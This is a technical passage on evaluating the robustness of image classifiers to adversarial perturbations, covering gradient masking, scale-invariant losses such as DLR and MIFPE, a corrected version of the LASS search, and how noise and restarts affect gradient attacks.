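Even without rounding, multiplying the logits can make the gradient point towards the wrong class. In the one-input example, an attack with r = 0.2 has to move towards C, because B is out of reach. With s = 1, the loss gradient is −1.3, which points towards C. With s = 10, p_B is about 22,000 times p_C, so the term for B dominates and the gradient is positive. The search then moves to u = 0.2, where A still leads B by 6, and stays there, missing the adversarial example on the other side.

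*SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) provides a real case of both zero and misleading gradients. SOAR is a training method that penalises an estimate of the worst loss in the box, calculated from first and second derivatives. An early version took the derivatives at the original image. The resulting networks were almost 100% confident and kept 89.24% accuracy under PGD, but adversarial examples made for a different network reduced their accuracy to 2.86%.

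Ma and colleagues then counted the non-zero entries in the loss gradient for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 inputs each. A network trained on PGD examples averaged all 3,072, while the early SOAR network averaged 1,043. The lower average could mean that about a third of the entries were non-zero in every image, or that all the entries were non-zero in about a third of the images. PGD could still make progress in the first case, but in the second it would fail completely on most images.

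The final version of SOAR takes the derivatives at a point one PGD step away from the image, where the network is less confident. Its gradients had an average of 3,069 non-zero entries, which Ma and colleagues took as evidence that PGD could use them. But a stronger attack with a different loss gave a very different result at r = 8/255.

| Network | Non-zero gradient entries | Robust accuracy, attack on cross-entropy | Robust accuracy, targeted attack on logit differences |
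|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD examples | 3,072 | 41.57% | 38.99% |
| SOAR, final version | 3,069 | 53.40% | 18.25% |

SOAR was the better defence against the first attack but much worse against the second. The second attack uses a different loss and also targets particular classes, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. Ma and colleagues suggest that the training may have overfitted to one type of attack, and that some masking may remain. In either case, a gradient can have almost no zero entries and still lead the search to the wrong places.

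Another warning sign is that PGD works best with an unusually large step size. For one defended network that Croce and Hein tested, PGD left a robust accuracy of 67.38% with steps of r/10 but 57.31% with steps of 2r, which can cross the whole box. Their full set of attacks left 36.64%. Croce and Hein describe PGD with such large steps as an informed random search, so if it works better than PGD with small steps, the local gradient is probably a poor guide.

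### Rescaling the logits

Dividing every logit by the same number greater than 1 shrinks the margins without moving the decision boundary. This can make the gradient of a saturated softmax large enough for the computer to represent.

In 2020, Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 images with r = 0.031, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without rescaling, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

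Their larger comparison shows how misleading the original result was. PGD gave the same robust accuracy, 78.94%, with three step sizes, with and without momentum, and with automatic steps, even with five restarts each. Other attacks reduced the figure to 40.22%, so the agreement between PGD runs didn't mean the measurement was reliable.

A fixed divisor cannot suit every image, since margins differ. A very large divisor makes all the probabilities nearly equal, so the gradient points towards an average of all the other classes instead of the ones with a chance of overtaking the predicted class.

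### Losses that do not depend on scale

One way to avoid exponentials is to use the negative margin as the loss:

L = −z_y + max z_i, over the classes i other than y

Carlini and Wagner had already used such a loss. Its weights are −1 for class y and +1 for the strongest other class, at any level of confidence. Scaling the logits changes the gradient's size but not its signs, except at extreme scales that cause rounding errors or overflow.

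Croce and Hein went a step further with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. With logits of 9, 3 and −9, the DLR loss is −6/18, or −0.33, and multiplying all three logits by 100 doesn't change it. Over 43 networks, average robust accuracy under the automatic version of PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the negative margin and 48.53% with DLR.

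DLR needs at least three classes, because with two the only possible divisor is the margin itself and the ratio would always be −1. Mahmood and colleagues therefore had to modify it for their two-class ballot data, and they note that their version amounts to Carlini and Wagner's loss.

A tie between the runner-up classes can also distort DLR. On the logits 9, −9 and −9, its gradient with respect to the logits is 0, 1/18 and −1/18, so a step would separate the two losing classes while giving no weight to the winning one.

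Yu and Xu proposed a third solution in 2023, called MIFPE, short for minimising the impact of floating-point errors. Yu and colleagues restate it as

L_MIFPE(z, y) = L_CE(T·z / Δ, y), with T = 1

where L_CE is the cross-entropy loss and Δ is the highest logit minus the second-highest. The division gives every image a margin of 1 before the softmax. With two classes, the predicted class always has a probability of 0.731, so its weight cannot round to zero. The program treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the rescaled margin would be 1 everywhere, and with two classes its slope would be zero.

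MIFPE divides the logits 9, −9 and −9 by 18 to get 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The weights from the softmax are then −0.424, 0.212 and 0.212, in the same −2:1:1 ratio as the exact cross-entropy gradient.

In July 2025, Yu and colleagues replaced the fixed T = 1 with a value t* that they calculate for each image at each step. They call the result T-MIFPE. While the attack has not yet succeeded, t* is the value of t that maximises

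g(t) = (t/Δ)(1 − p_y)

where p_y is the probability after rescaling. A large g makes the gradient large relative to the rounding error. Setting the derivative to zero gives

t* = Δ·B(B − 1) / (−S)

B is the sum of exp(c(z_j − z_(1))) over all classes, with c = t/Δ, and S is the same sum with each term multiplied by z_j − z_(1). Both depend on t, so the equation defines t* only implicitly. With two classes it reduces to t = 1 + e^−t, whose solution is about 1.28. At this theoretical optimum, Δ·g(t) is 0.278, only slightly higher than the 0.269 at the original choice of t = 1.

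Yu and colleagues compared the losses using 100 steps of PGD. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks from four training methods, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The last column gives the result for a set of attacks totaling at least 4,900 steps.

| Training method | Cross-entropy | Negative margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | Several attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
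| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.18% | 60.51% | 60.60% | 60.10% | 60.09% | 60.04% |
| YOPO | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.08% | 45.08% | 44.83% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

The first row is the network on which Croce and Hein tried rescaling. All four alternative losses remove most of the masking there, and the simple negative margin removes slightly more than T-MIFPE. For YOPO, the two MIFPE losses are stronger than cross-entropy, while the negative margin and DLR are weaker. Yu and colleagues suggest that the two weaker losses lose information by discarding some of the logits.

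The MIFPE paper attributes the loss's advantage to smaller rounding errors. This explanation is convincing for the first row, but less so for the difference between MIFPE and T-MIFPE. At t = 1 the rounding error in fp32 is already less than a millionth of the weight, and a sign step ignores the remaining difference in size. The small gains from t* more likely come from how rescaling shifts weight between the classes.

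### Which failures a better loss cures

Changing the loss works when the logits have useful gradients but the loss weights them badly. It therefore fixes gradients that vanish because of rounding in a confident softmax, without adding noise. The fall from 79.12% to about 40% in the first row is strong evidence of this, because the network and the number of steps stayed the same.

The same reasoning applies to stationary points where the gradients of different classes cancel, and to gradients that favour the wrong class. Rescaling alone does not reliably fix the second problem. In the one-input example with s = 10, MIFPE restores the scale to s = 1 and correctly moves towards C, while the negative margin and DLR both move towards B. But if the slope of C were −5 instead of −20, C would be 0.4 away and B still 0.5 away, and MIFPE would also move towards B. At r = 0.45 it would miss the only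 adversarial examples in the box. Running a separate attack for each of the other classes finds C in both versions.

No loss can provide a gradient direction where all the logits are flat, whether on a plateau or at a stationary point. A better loss also doesn't fix gradients that mislead because the logits' slopes change sharply within the box. This may be happening with MMA training, where T-MIFPE lowers accuracy only to 47.05% but the larger set of attacks lowers it to 39.76%. In such cases the attacker has to evaluate the network at other points in the box, including some that the current gradient does not lead to.

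## The Langevin adversarial sample search, step by step

Langevin adversarial sample search, or LASS, is PGD with random noise added to every step. Arpit and colleagues expected the noise to move the search off stationary points and make it explore the box more thoroughly. Whether noise can free a stuck search depends on why the gradient is zero.

### The printed algorithm

The search takes a data point x, a radius r, a step size α, a noise size β and a source of random numbers η. In the experiments, η came from the standard normal distribution, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. In the notation of the paper, the search runs as follows:

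1. Set the moving point x̃ equal to x, and leave the result x̂ empty.
2. Compute the step Δ = α·sign(∂f_k(x)/∂x) + β·η.
3. Add Δ to x̃.
4. Clip x̃ to the box of radius r around x.
5. Compare the predicted classes at x̃ and x. If they differ, store x̃ as x̂ and stop. Otherwise return to step 2, unless the number of passes has reached its limit.

The point x counts as critical if x̂ is not empty at the end. The search stops at the first point it reaches with a different class, which need not be the nearest one. Arpit and colleagues call a search that finds such a point "converged", although it does not settle there.

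The paper gives no value for the limit on passes, although the measured CSR depends on it. The noise does not shrink from pass to pass, so every extra pass is another chance of success. With the same random numbers, a longer search finds every critical sample that a shorter one finds, and possibly more.

The name "Langevin" fits only loosely, because Langevin dynamics follows the gradient itself rather than its sign. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model* (2022) also gives the proper noise size as √(2α), which is 0.71 for the α of 0.25 that Arpit and colleagues used. They set β to 0.2 instead.

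### Mistakes in the listing

Step 2 computes the gradient at the original point x, which never moves. If that gradient is zero, the first term of Δ is zero on every pass. The noise may move x̃ to a point where the gradient is useful, but the program never computes it there. LASS then becomes a random walk through the box, which has almost no chance of success when an adversarial example requires thousands of coordinates to move in the right directions. The noise can serve the purpose Arpit and colleagues gave it only if the gradient is computed at x̃.

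When the slopes at x are non-zero, the mistake keeps the search moving toward the corner that FGSM would pick, as does the error in the PGD formula of Mądry and colleagues.

It is also unclear which output f_k is. Arpit and colleagues write the outputs as f_1 to f_k, so k is the number of classes and f_k, read literally, is the score of the last class. With the ten digits in their usual order, the search would push every image towards "9", and images already classified as 9 would move deeper into their own class.

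If k is instead the predicted class, the plus sign in step 2 is wrong, because the search would raise the score it needs to lower. On a third reading, the plus sign is correct if f_k stands for a loss on the predicted class. This reading also fits the paper's description of LASS as Langevin dynamics applied to FGSM, since FGSM raises a loss.

The algorithm also has two smaller errors. Its loop runs "while not converged or max iter reached", which, taken literally as code, would keep it running after it reaches the limit. It should run only while the search has neither succeeded nor reached its limit. In the clipping line, one x has a superscript i that should be a subscript.

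The two versions of Arpit and colleagues' paper differ in wording but have the same listing and default settings. Neither version links to code, nor does the paper's page in the conference proceedings. *Deep Nets Don't Learn via Memorization*, a poster by Krueger, Ballas and colleagues on the same experiments, defines critical samples in words but has no listing or settings. The published text therefore doesn't show which search produced the published ratios. Arpit and colleagues probably ran something close to the corrected search below, because the printed one contradicts their explanation of the noise.

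### Logits or probabilities

Flipping the sign in step 2 is enough if f holds softmax probabilities, but not if it holds logits. Arpit and colleagues call f the network's output vector, and the image network they describe ends in a softmax, so f more likely holds probabilities.

The cross-entropy loss L on the predicted class y is −ln p_y, so its gradient is −∇p_y / p_y. Dividing by p_y, which is positive, doesn't change any signs, so lowering p_y and raising L give the same sign step.

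The gradient of the logit z_y contains no information about the other classes. In the two-pixel example, z_A = 2x_1 doesn't depend on x_2, so only the noise changes x_2 in a search that lowers z_A. The table shows the effect of a full step without noise at r = 0.1, starting from a margin of 0.3.

| What the step does | Signs of the step | Margin after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the logit of A | (+1, 0) | 0.6 |
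| Lowers the logit of A | (−1, 0) | 0.0 |
| Lowers the probability of A | (−1, +1) | −0.1 |
| Raises the cross-entropy loss on A | (−1, +1) | −0.1 |

The first row is the printed listing with k as the predicted class, and it doubles the margin. Lowering the logit of A moves the point to the decision boundary but not across it.

Probabilities also bring back the rounding errors of a confident softmax, whether the program differentiates p_y or L. Lowering the margin directly avoids them.

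### A version that works

With these repairs, the algorithm becomes:

```
y ← class with the highest logit at x
x̃ ← x
repeat at most T times:
    g ← gradient of L(x̃, y) with respect to x̃
    η ← n independent standard normal numbers
    x̃ ← x̃ + α·sign(g) + β·η
    for each coordinate i:
        x̃_i ← min(max(x̃_i, x_i − r), x_i + r)
    if the class with the highest logit at x̃ is not y:
        return x̃
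return nothing
```

T is the maximum number of passes, and L can be the cross-entropy loss or the negative margin. The clipping line keeps x̃ in the box but may still leave pixels outside their valid brightness range.

In the two-pixel example, r = 0.1, so scaling the defaults in proportion to the radius gives α = 0.083 and β = 0.067. Suppose the noise draws are (0.9, −0.3) on the first pass and (−0.6, 0.3) on the second.

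| Pass | Sign step | Noise | Point before clipping | Point after clipping | Margin of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.083, +0.083) | (+0.060, −0.020) | (0.477, 0.463) | (0.477, 0.463) | 0.167 |
| 2 | (−0.083, +0.083) | (−0.040, +0.020) | (0.353, 0.567) | (0.400, 0.500) | −0.100 |

On the first pass, the noise cancels most of the movement of x_1, and the class stays A. On the second pass, both coordinates move outside the box, and clipping puts the point on the corner that FGSM reaches in one step.

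In September 2024, the site ecntu published an independent partial reproduction that makes the same main repairs. Its code computes the cross-entropy loss on the originally predicted class, takes the gradient at the current point and stops after ten passes. It compares each new prediction with the previous one rather than the original, but the result is the same because the search ends the first time the class changes.

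### One coordinate at the default settings

Arpit and colleagues used α = 0.25, β = 0.2 and r = 0.3. The effect of these numbers is easiest to see in a single coordinate. Let u be its displacement from the original value, and suppose that increasing u raises the loss. The first step takes u from 0 to

0.25 + 0.2η

before clipping. Without noise, u would stop just short of the upper face of the box at 0.3. With noise, the step reaches or passes that face if η is above 0.25, which has a probability of 40.1%. It goes against the gradient if η is below −1.25, which has a probability of 10.6%.

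If the slope is zero, only the noise moves the coordinate. It then reaches one face if η is above 1.5 and the other if η is below −1.5, each with a probability of 6.7%. The table gives the probabilities of where the coordinate ends up after one step.

| Start | Slope | Upper face | Inside the box | Lower face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Positive | 40.1% | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Centre | Zero | 6.7% | 86.6% | 6.7% |
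| Upper face | Positive | 89.4% | 10.6% | 0.001% |
| Lower face | Positive | 4.0% | 85.4% | 10.6% |

A coordinate that has reached the correct face usually stays there, since only a noise draw below −1.25 can move it back inside. If the slope stays positive, the chance of being on the upper face is 40% after one step and 73% after two. It then levels off at

exp(−Σ Φ(−1.25√n) / n) ≈ 0.876

where n runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal number is below a. This is Spitzer's formula for a random walk with a barrier. It ignores the lower face, which the coordinate almost never reaches.

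In an image with 3,072 inputs, LASS therefore ends up with about 2,690 coordinates on the faces that FGSM would choose and about 380 inside. Those inside are on average 0.11 short of the face, so most are still on the same side of the centre as the face. At these settings, LASS is much like repeated FGSM with a minority of coordinates disturbed.

The noise makes LASS slightly weaker than FGSM on a linear classifier with two classes. The average displacement is 0.193 after the first step and approaches 0.287, which is 96% of the radius, so LASS reduces the margin by about 96% as much as moving to the best corner would.

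The earlier example with 3,072 slopes of +1 or −1 and r = 0.03 shows when this matters. The best corner lowers the margin by 92.16. With α and β scaled down to match the radius, LASS would lower it by about 59 on the first step and about 88 in the long run. It would almost certainly find an adversarial example on the first pass for the image with a margin of 50. For the image with a margin of 92, it would fall about 4 short, which is roughly 14 standard deviations of the noise-induced fluctuation. LASS would therefore practically never find that image to be critical, although FGSM does so in one step. Also testing the noise-free FGSM point would catch such cases with little extra computation.

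On a nonlinear network, the step size matters as much as the noise. Each step is five sixths of the radius, compared with a quarter in typical PGD settings. If the slope changes sign while a coordinate is on the upper face, the next step takes it to 0.05 on average and past the centre 40% of the time. LASS can therefore move quickly between distant parts of the box, but it follows gradual changes in the slopes less closely than PGD with short steps does.

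Some coordinates have a slope of zero because the network discards them. The image network that Arpit and colleagues describe first crops two pixels from every edge. If the input is a full 32 by 32 colour image, 720 of its 3,072 numbers never reach the later layers. LASS moves these numbers by noise alone, which has no effect on the prediction.

### The scale of the radius

The probabilities above depend only on the ratios between α, β and r, so they are the same on any brightness scale. The number of critical samples does depend on the scale, which the paper doesn't make entirely clear. Arpit and colleagues justify r = 0.3 by noting that such a change is too small to notice on "a 0-255 pixel scale", but they don't state the range of the network's inputs.

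| Scale of the inputs | r = 0.3 in brightness levels out of 255 | r on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 0.3 | 0.0012 |
| Divided by the standard deviation of CIFAR-10 colours | about 15 | about 0.06 |
| 0 to 1 | 76.5 | 0.3 |

The most likely scale is 0 to 255. On a scale of 0 to 1, the radius would allow a change of 76.5 levels, which would be plainly visible and so contradict the justification. It would also make almost every image critical in an ordinary network, judging by the FGSM results of Goodfellow and colleagues at a radius of 0.25. But Arpit and colleagues report a CSR that rises gradually during training and differs between datasets.

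Their experiments on regularisation, the use of restrictions that keep a network from memorising its training data, also suggest that the inputs use a scale from 0 to 255. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviations of up to 5, which is mild on that scale but would hide an image on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence, because researchers often include uselessly large values when they try out a range of settings.

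If the scale is 0 to 255, the box is smaller than the wording suggests. Ordinary image files store whole brightness levels, so a change of 0.3 rounds back to the original value, and any adversarial example in the box would be lost when saved. Critical samples can still be counted, because the decision boundary depends on the network and not on the file format.

Arpit and colleagues also tried other values of r and reached the same conclusions. They don't list the values, so it is hard to tell for what range of r the conclusions hold.

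Later work has the same problem. In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) measured the CSR of networks they had trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images with wrong labels. The paper repeats the definition but gives no values for r, α, β or the limit on passes. Before feeding CIFAR-10 images to the network, they subtracted each colour's mean and divided by its standard deviation, which is about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If they applied the default radius to these rescaled values, their box was about 50 times as wide as a box of 0.3 brightness levels.

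The step sizes have to change with the radius. The ecntu reproduction uses images on a scale from 0 to 1 and divides all three defaults by 255, which keeps their ratios. But its text gives the original radius as 30/255, which is probably a hundred times too large. It also measures the CSR with r = 40/255 while leaving α at 0.25/255 and β at 0.2/255.

In ten passes, the sign steps can move a coordinate by at most 2.5/255, and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.63/255. Even the coordinate that moves furthest would typically stay within 5/255 of its original value, far from the faces of the box. Reaching a face would take about 160 passes in a constant direction. The reported CSR is a valid lower bound for r = 40/255, but any radius above 5/255 would have produced nearly the same search.

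The opposite mismatch occurs if a programmer divides r by 255 but leaves α at 0.25 and β at 0.2. Almost every step then overshoots the box, and clipping puts nearly every coordinate on a face. With a constant non-zero slope, a coordinate lands on the correct face 89.4% of the time and on the wrong one 10.6% of the time, almost regardless of its previous position. The average displacement toward the correct face is therefore 79% of r on every pass. On a linear classifier with many inputs, this search would usually miss critical samples whose distance to the boundary is between 79% and 100% of r.

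## What added noise can and cannot escape

Random noise can move a search off a point where the gradient is zero, but it supplies no useful direction. Whether the search then finds an adversarial example depends on the gradients at the points the noise reaches. Attackers add noise before the first gradient step or at every step, or they average the gradient over many noisy copies of the input.

### Update rules and their cost

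Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, introduced R+FGSM, which takes a random step of size α and then spends the rest of the radius on one sign step:

x' = x + α·sign(η)

x̂ = x' + (r − α)·sign(∇L(x', y))

Here η is a list of n independent standard normal numbers, and the random step moves every coordinate up or down by exactly α. Together the two steps move each coordinate by at most r, so the result is always inside the box.

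PGD can also start from a random point, x_0 = x + u, and then take its usual steps. Mądry and colleagues draw each coordinate of u uniformly between −r and r. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) uses a smaller range, the size of one step. A restart is another run from a new random point.

LASS, in its corrected form, adds fresh noise to every sign step before clipping.

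An attacker who averages instead computes the gradient at m noisy copies of the current point and takes one step along the sign of the mean:

g_t = (1/m)·( ∇L(x_t + σ·η_1, y) + … + ∇L(x_t + σ·η_m, y) )

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α·sign(g_t) )

In this case the noise changes where the program computes gradients but does not move the search point directly. Drawing random numbers takes very little time compared with backpropagation, so the number of gradients computed is a fair measure of the compute used.

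| Method | Gradients per image | With T = 100, R = 20 and m = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| R+FGSM | 1 | 1 |
| PGD, one random start | T | 100 |
| PGD, R random starts | R·T | 2,000 |
| LASS | T | 100 |
| PGD, averaging over m copies | m·T | 10,000 |

These are upper limits for a search that stops at its first success.

### A stationary point

Suppose an image has 3,072 inputs and the margin near it is

50 − (a·d)²

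where d is the perturbation and a is a vector of length 1 spread evenly over the inputs, so that each entry is +0.018 or −0.018. The class changes when a·d goes above 7.07 or below −7.07. With r = 0.3, the best corners of the box reach 16.6 and −16.6, so the image is critical.

The gradient of the margin is −2(a·d)a, which is zero at the image itself. FGSM therefore stays where it is, and so does PGD without a random start.

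The first pass of LASS, with its default α of 0.25 and β of 0.2, consists of noise alone. The noise changes a·d by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, or 0.18 after clipping. That lowers the margin by only about 0.03, but the gradient is no longer zero. On the second pass every coordinate gets a push in the right direction, and the pushes add up to

0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 13.9

Clipping and the second draw of noise reduce the total, but a·d still ends far beyond the boundary.

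| Search | Gradients | Size of a·d | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| LASS, one pass | 1 | about 0.2 | about 50 |
| LASS, two passes | 2 | about 9.35 | about −37 |
| R+FGSM with α = 0.15 | 1 | about 8.4 | about −21 |

The noise only determines which of two equally good corners the search moves toward. The amount of noise hardly matters, because a sign step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. One random start is enough here, and adding noise on later passes has no further benefit.

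Because the printed LASS listing keeps its gradient fixed at the original image, it would need noise alone to bring a·d to 7.07. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of that on any one pass is below 1 in 10^120.

### A plateau

Now let the margin be flat near the image and fall only further out:

50 − (|a·d| − 4)² where |a·d| is above 4, and 50 elsewhere

The class changes when the size of a·d passes 11.07, which is well inside the box. A single sign step in the right direction would be enough, since it changes a·d by 13.9. But the gradient is zero until the size of a·d passes 4, so only noise can move the search past 4.

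As long as the gradient is zero, each coordinate moves by its own noise and gets clipped separately. The coordinates therefore stay independent. Each has a mean of zero and lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so its variance is at most 0.09. The variance of a·d is then

a_1²·Var(d_1) + … + a_n²·Var(d_n) ≤ 0.09·(a_1² + … + a_n²) = 0.09

since a has length 1. The standard deviation of a·d never exceeds 0.3, however long the search runs. The edge of the plateau is more than 13 standard deviations away.

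Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a bound on the probability. For a sum of independent terms with means of zero, the chance of reaching t is at most exp(−2t²/W), where W is the sum of the squared widths of their ranges. The term a_i·d_i has a range of width 0.6|a_i|, so W is 0.36. With t = 4 this gives

exp(−2 × 16 / 0.36) ≈ exp(−89) ≈ 2.5 × 10^−39

On any pass, the chance of leaving the plateau on either side is at most twice that. Even over a billion passes, the probability of escaping at least once is at most 5 × 10^−30.

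The box makes a longer search useless. Without the box, the noise would accumulate, and after 400 passes a·d would have a standard deviation of 4. A typical coordinate would also have moved by about 4, which is 13 times the radius.

Restarts don't help either. With a uniformly random start, a·d has a standard deviation of 0.17, and the same Hoeffding bound applies to every new start. Averaging gradients over noisy copies fails because nearly every copy also lies on the plateau, where the gradient is zero.

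Noise can cross a plateau when few inputs matter. Suppose a is spread over k inputs and the plateau extends over the same share of the way to the best corner, 24%. The chance of getting past either side in one pass is then at most 2·exp(−0.029k). This bound is about 11% for 100 inputs, so a long search may well succeed, but it falls below 1 in 10^12 for 1,000 inputs.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved a related result about training, where the search changes the network's weights instead of an input. The network has to learn a parity, the product of a chosen set of s inputs that are each +1 or −1. A network with one hidden layer of s + 1 ReLUs can represent this function exactly. Training uses gradient descent with Gaussian noise in every step:

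θ_(t+1) = θ_t − λ∇F(θ_t) − ξ_t

Here θ is the list of weights, λ is the step size, and F is the training objective, which is −1 for a perfect network and 0 for a useless one. If s is large enough compared with the logarithms of the network's size and the number of steps, the final value of F is within exp(−s/18) of zero with high probability. For s = 900, this bound is about 2 × 10^−22.

The proof shows that the gradient is exponentially small in s for almost all weights, so the run is nearly a Gaussian random walk. As in the plateau example, a good solution exists, but the noise doesn't lead to it. The theorem doesn't apply directly to LASS, because the gradients in the theorem are tiny rather than zero, and a sign step would turn a tiny gradient into a full-sized move.

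### What saddle-point theory guarantees

Optimisation theory has a general version of the stationary-point example. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, study gradient descent on a function f that can have saddle points, where the gradient is zero but f falls in some direction. They use the term for local maxima too. Their method, perturbed gradient descent, shares the abbreviation PGD with projected gradient descent but is a different algorithm:

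1. If the gradient is small and there has been no recent perturbation, add a random vector from a small ball.
2. Take ordinary gradient steps.
3. If f has not fallen by a set amount after a set number of steps, stop and return the point from before the perturbation.

The theorem assumes that the gradient and second derivatives of f change at limited rates, where ρ is the limit for the second derivatives. With high probability, the method returns a point where the gradient's norm is at most ε and no direction has curvature below −√(ρε). The number of steps grows as 1/ε² and as (ln n)⁴, where n is the number of inputs. An earlier guarantee for noisy gradient descent needed at least n⁴ steps. For 3,072 inputs, n⁴ is about 9 × 10^13 and (ln n)⁴ is about 4,200, although the constants in the two results differ.

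In their proof, Jin and colleagues show that the region from which gradient descent would stay stuck is very thin along the direction in which f curves down most steeply, so a random perturbation rarely lands in it. In the stationary-point example, this region consists of the points where a·d is almost zero. Each ordinary gradient step of size 0.5 doubles a·d, so after a perturbation of 0.18 the search crosses the boundary in six steps.

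A plateau satisfies the theorem's stopping conditions because its gradient and curvature are both zero. A local minimum of the margin where the margin is still positive also satisfies them. The method would correctly return either point, though neither would be an adversarial example. The theorem therefore guarantees that the search escapes saddle points, but not that it ends on the other side of a decision boundary.

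Some of its assumptions also fail in gradient attacks. LASS and PGD take steps based on the sign of the gradient and must stay inside a box. Jin and colleagues list constraints as an open problem.

ReLU networks are not smooth. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, point out that the saddle points and local minima of these networks occur where linear pieces meet, and that the gradient nearby can be large. A method that waits for a small gradient before adding noise would therefore often fail.

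Their algorithm, which maximises a network's output over a box, instead uses its own progress to decide when to add noise. After a set number of very small improvements, it restarts from the best point so far plus Gaussian noise, then returns to the box. It overtook competing local searches as the networks grew, but those searches solve a series of linear or mixed-integer programs, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

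Theory favours adding noise during the run over adding it only at the start. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) prove that gradient descent from a random start can take exponentially many steps, even on fairly natural functions, while gradient descent with repeated perturbations needs only polynomially many. A random start moves the search off one saddle point, but the search may later come very close to another.

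*On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extends the guarantees to gradients that are random estimates. The number of steps then grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors.

### R+FGSM and misleading gradients

Tramèr and colleagues designed R+FGSM for networks whose gradients were misleading rather than zero. Kurakin and colleagues had trained an image network, Inception v3, on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step. The network resisted single-step attacks, but mostly because its loss curved sharply close to each image. A flat loss was not the cause, since the network's average gradient was larger than the ordinarily trained network's, 0.17 against 0.10.

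The main test used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, with r = 16/256. Each gradient step moved the image toward the class with the lowest score. The random step used half the radius, as did each step in the attack with two gradient steps.

| Network | Error without attack | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
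| Inception v3, trained on single-step examples | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on single-step examples | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

For the second network, the plain gradient step raised the error by less than 5 percentage points, while adding the random step brought the increase to almost 43. A random first half-step also worked better on this network than a first half-step along the gradient. In the other three networks, computing a second gradient raised the error more than the random step did. Noise therefore helps most where the gradient at the image is unusually bad, and an attacker who has the compute for a second gradient should usually use it.

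Perturbations computed on other networks also revealed the weakness. The second network had an error of 36.3% against single steps computed on Inception v4, compared with 26.6% against single steps computed on the network itself.

The random step uses up part of the radius, leaving less for the gradient step. In the earlier linear example, with 3,072 slopes of +1 or −1, a margin of 50 and r = 0.03, FGSM lowers the margin by 92 and finds the adversarial example. R+FGSM with α = 0.015 lowers it by 46, give or take 0.8, and almost always misses.

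*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that a random start weakened a one-step attack in practice. In the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, the random step strengthened the attack even on ordinarily trained networks. The two results are compatible if the networks differed in how sharply the loss curved near the images.

The sources also disagree about whether random steps prevent gradient masking when researchers use them in training. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* found that they did. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained a digit classifier on R+FGSM examples, it reached over 90% accuracy against R+FGSM and only 18% against 20 steps of PGD. Evidently, a network can learn to defeat a single noisy step, just as it can a single plain step.

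R+FGSM is still useful as a test for gradient masking because it takes little compute. Vivek and Babu trained a network on FGSM examples of CIFAR-10 images and tracked how far apart its logits were on FGSM and R+FGSM examples. The distance was small at first and grew after about 8,000 training iterations, as the network began to mask its gradients. The distance stayed fairly small for a network trained on PGD examples.

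### Restarts

Restarts help when different starting points lead to different results. If a single run finds an adversarial example with probability p, then R independent runs find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^R. For example, if p = 0.001, a thousand runs have a 63% chance of finding at least one. On the plateau, p is in practice 0, so more runs don't help.

Mądry and colleagues measured the effect on a digit classifier trained to resist PGD, with r = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

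| Steps per run | Runs | Gradients per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Each added gradient lowered the accuracy more at first. Increasing the run from 40 to 100 gradients lowered it by 1.4 points, while the next 1,900 gradients lowered it by another 2.5.

In one experiment, PGD was run from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final points were about as far apart as random points in the box, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme values. Most restarts therefore find a different point that is no better. Restarts change the outcome mainly for images whose final losses are close to the value at which the predicted class changes.

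Using many more restarts can still lower the measured accuracy. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack had 100 steps. Marius Mosbach then attacked it with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, which took up to 100,000 gradients per image, and the accuracy fell to 52.9%. Mosbach used 1,000 test images, so sampling error alone could account for a point or two of the difference.

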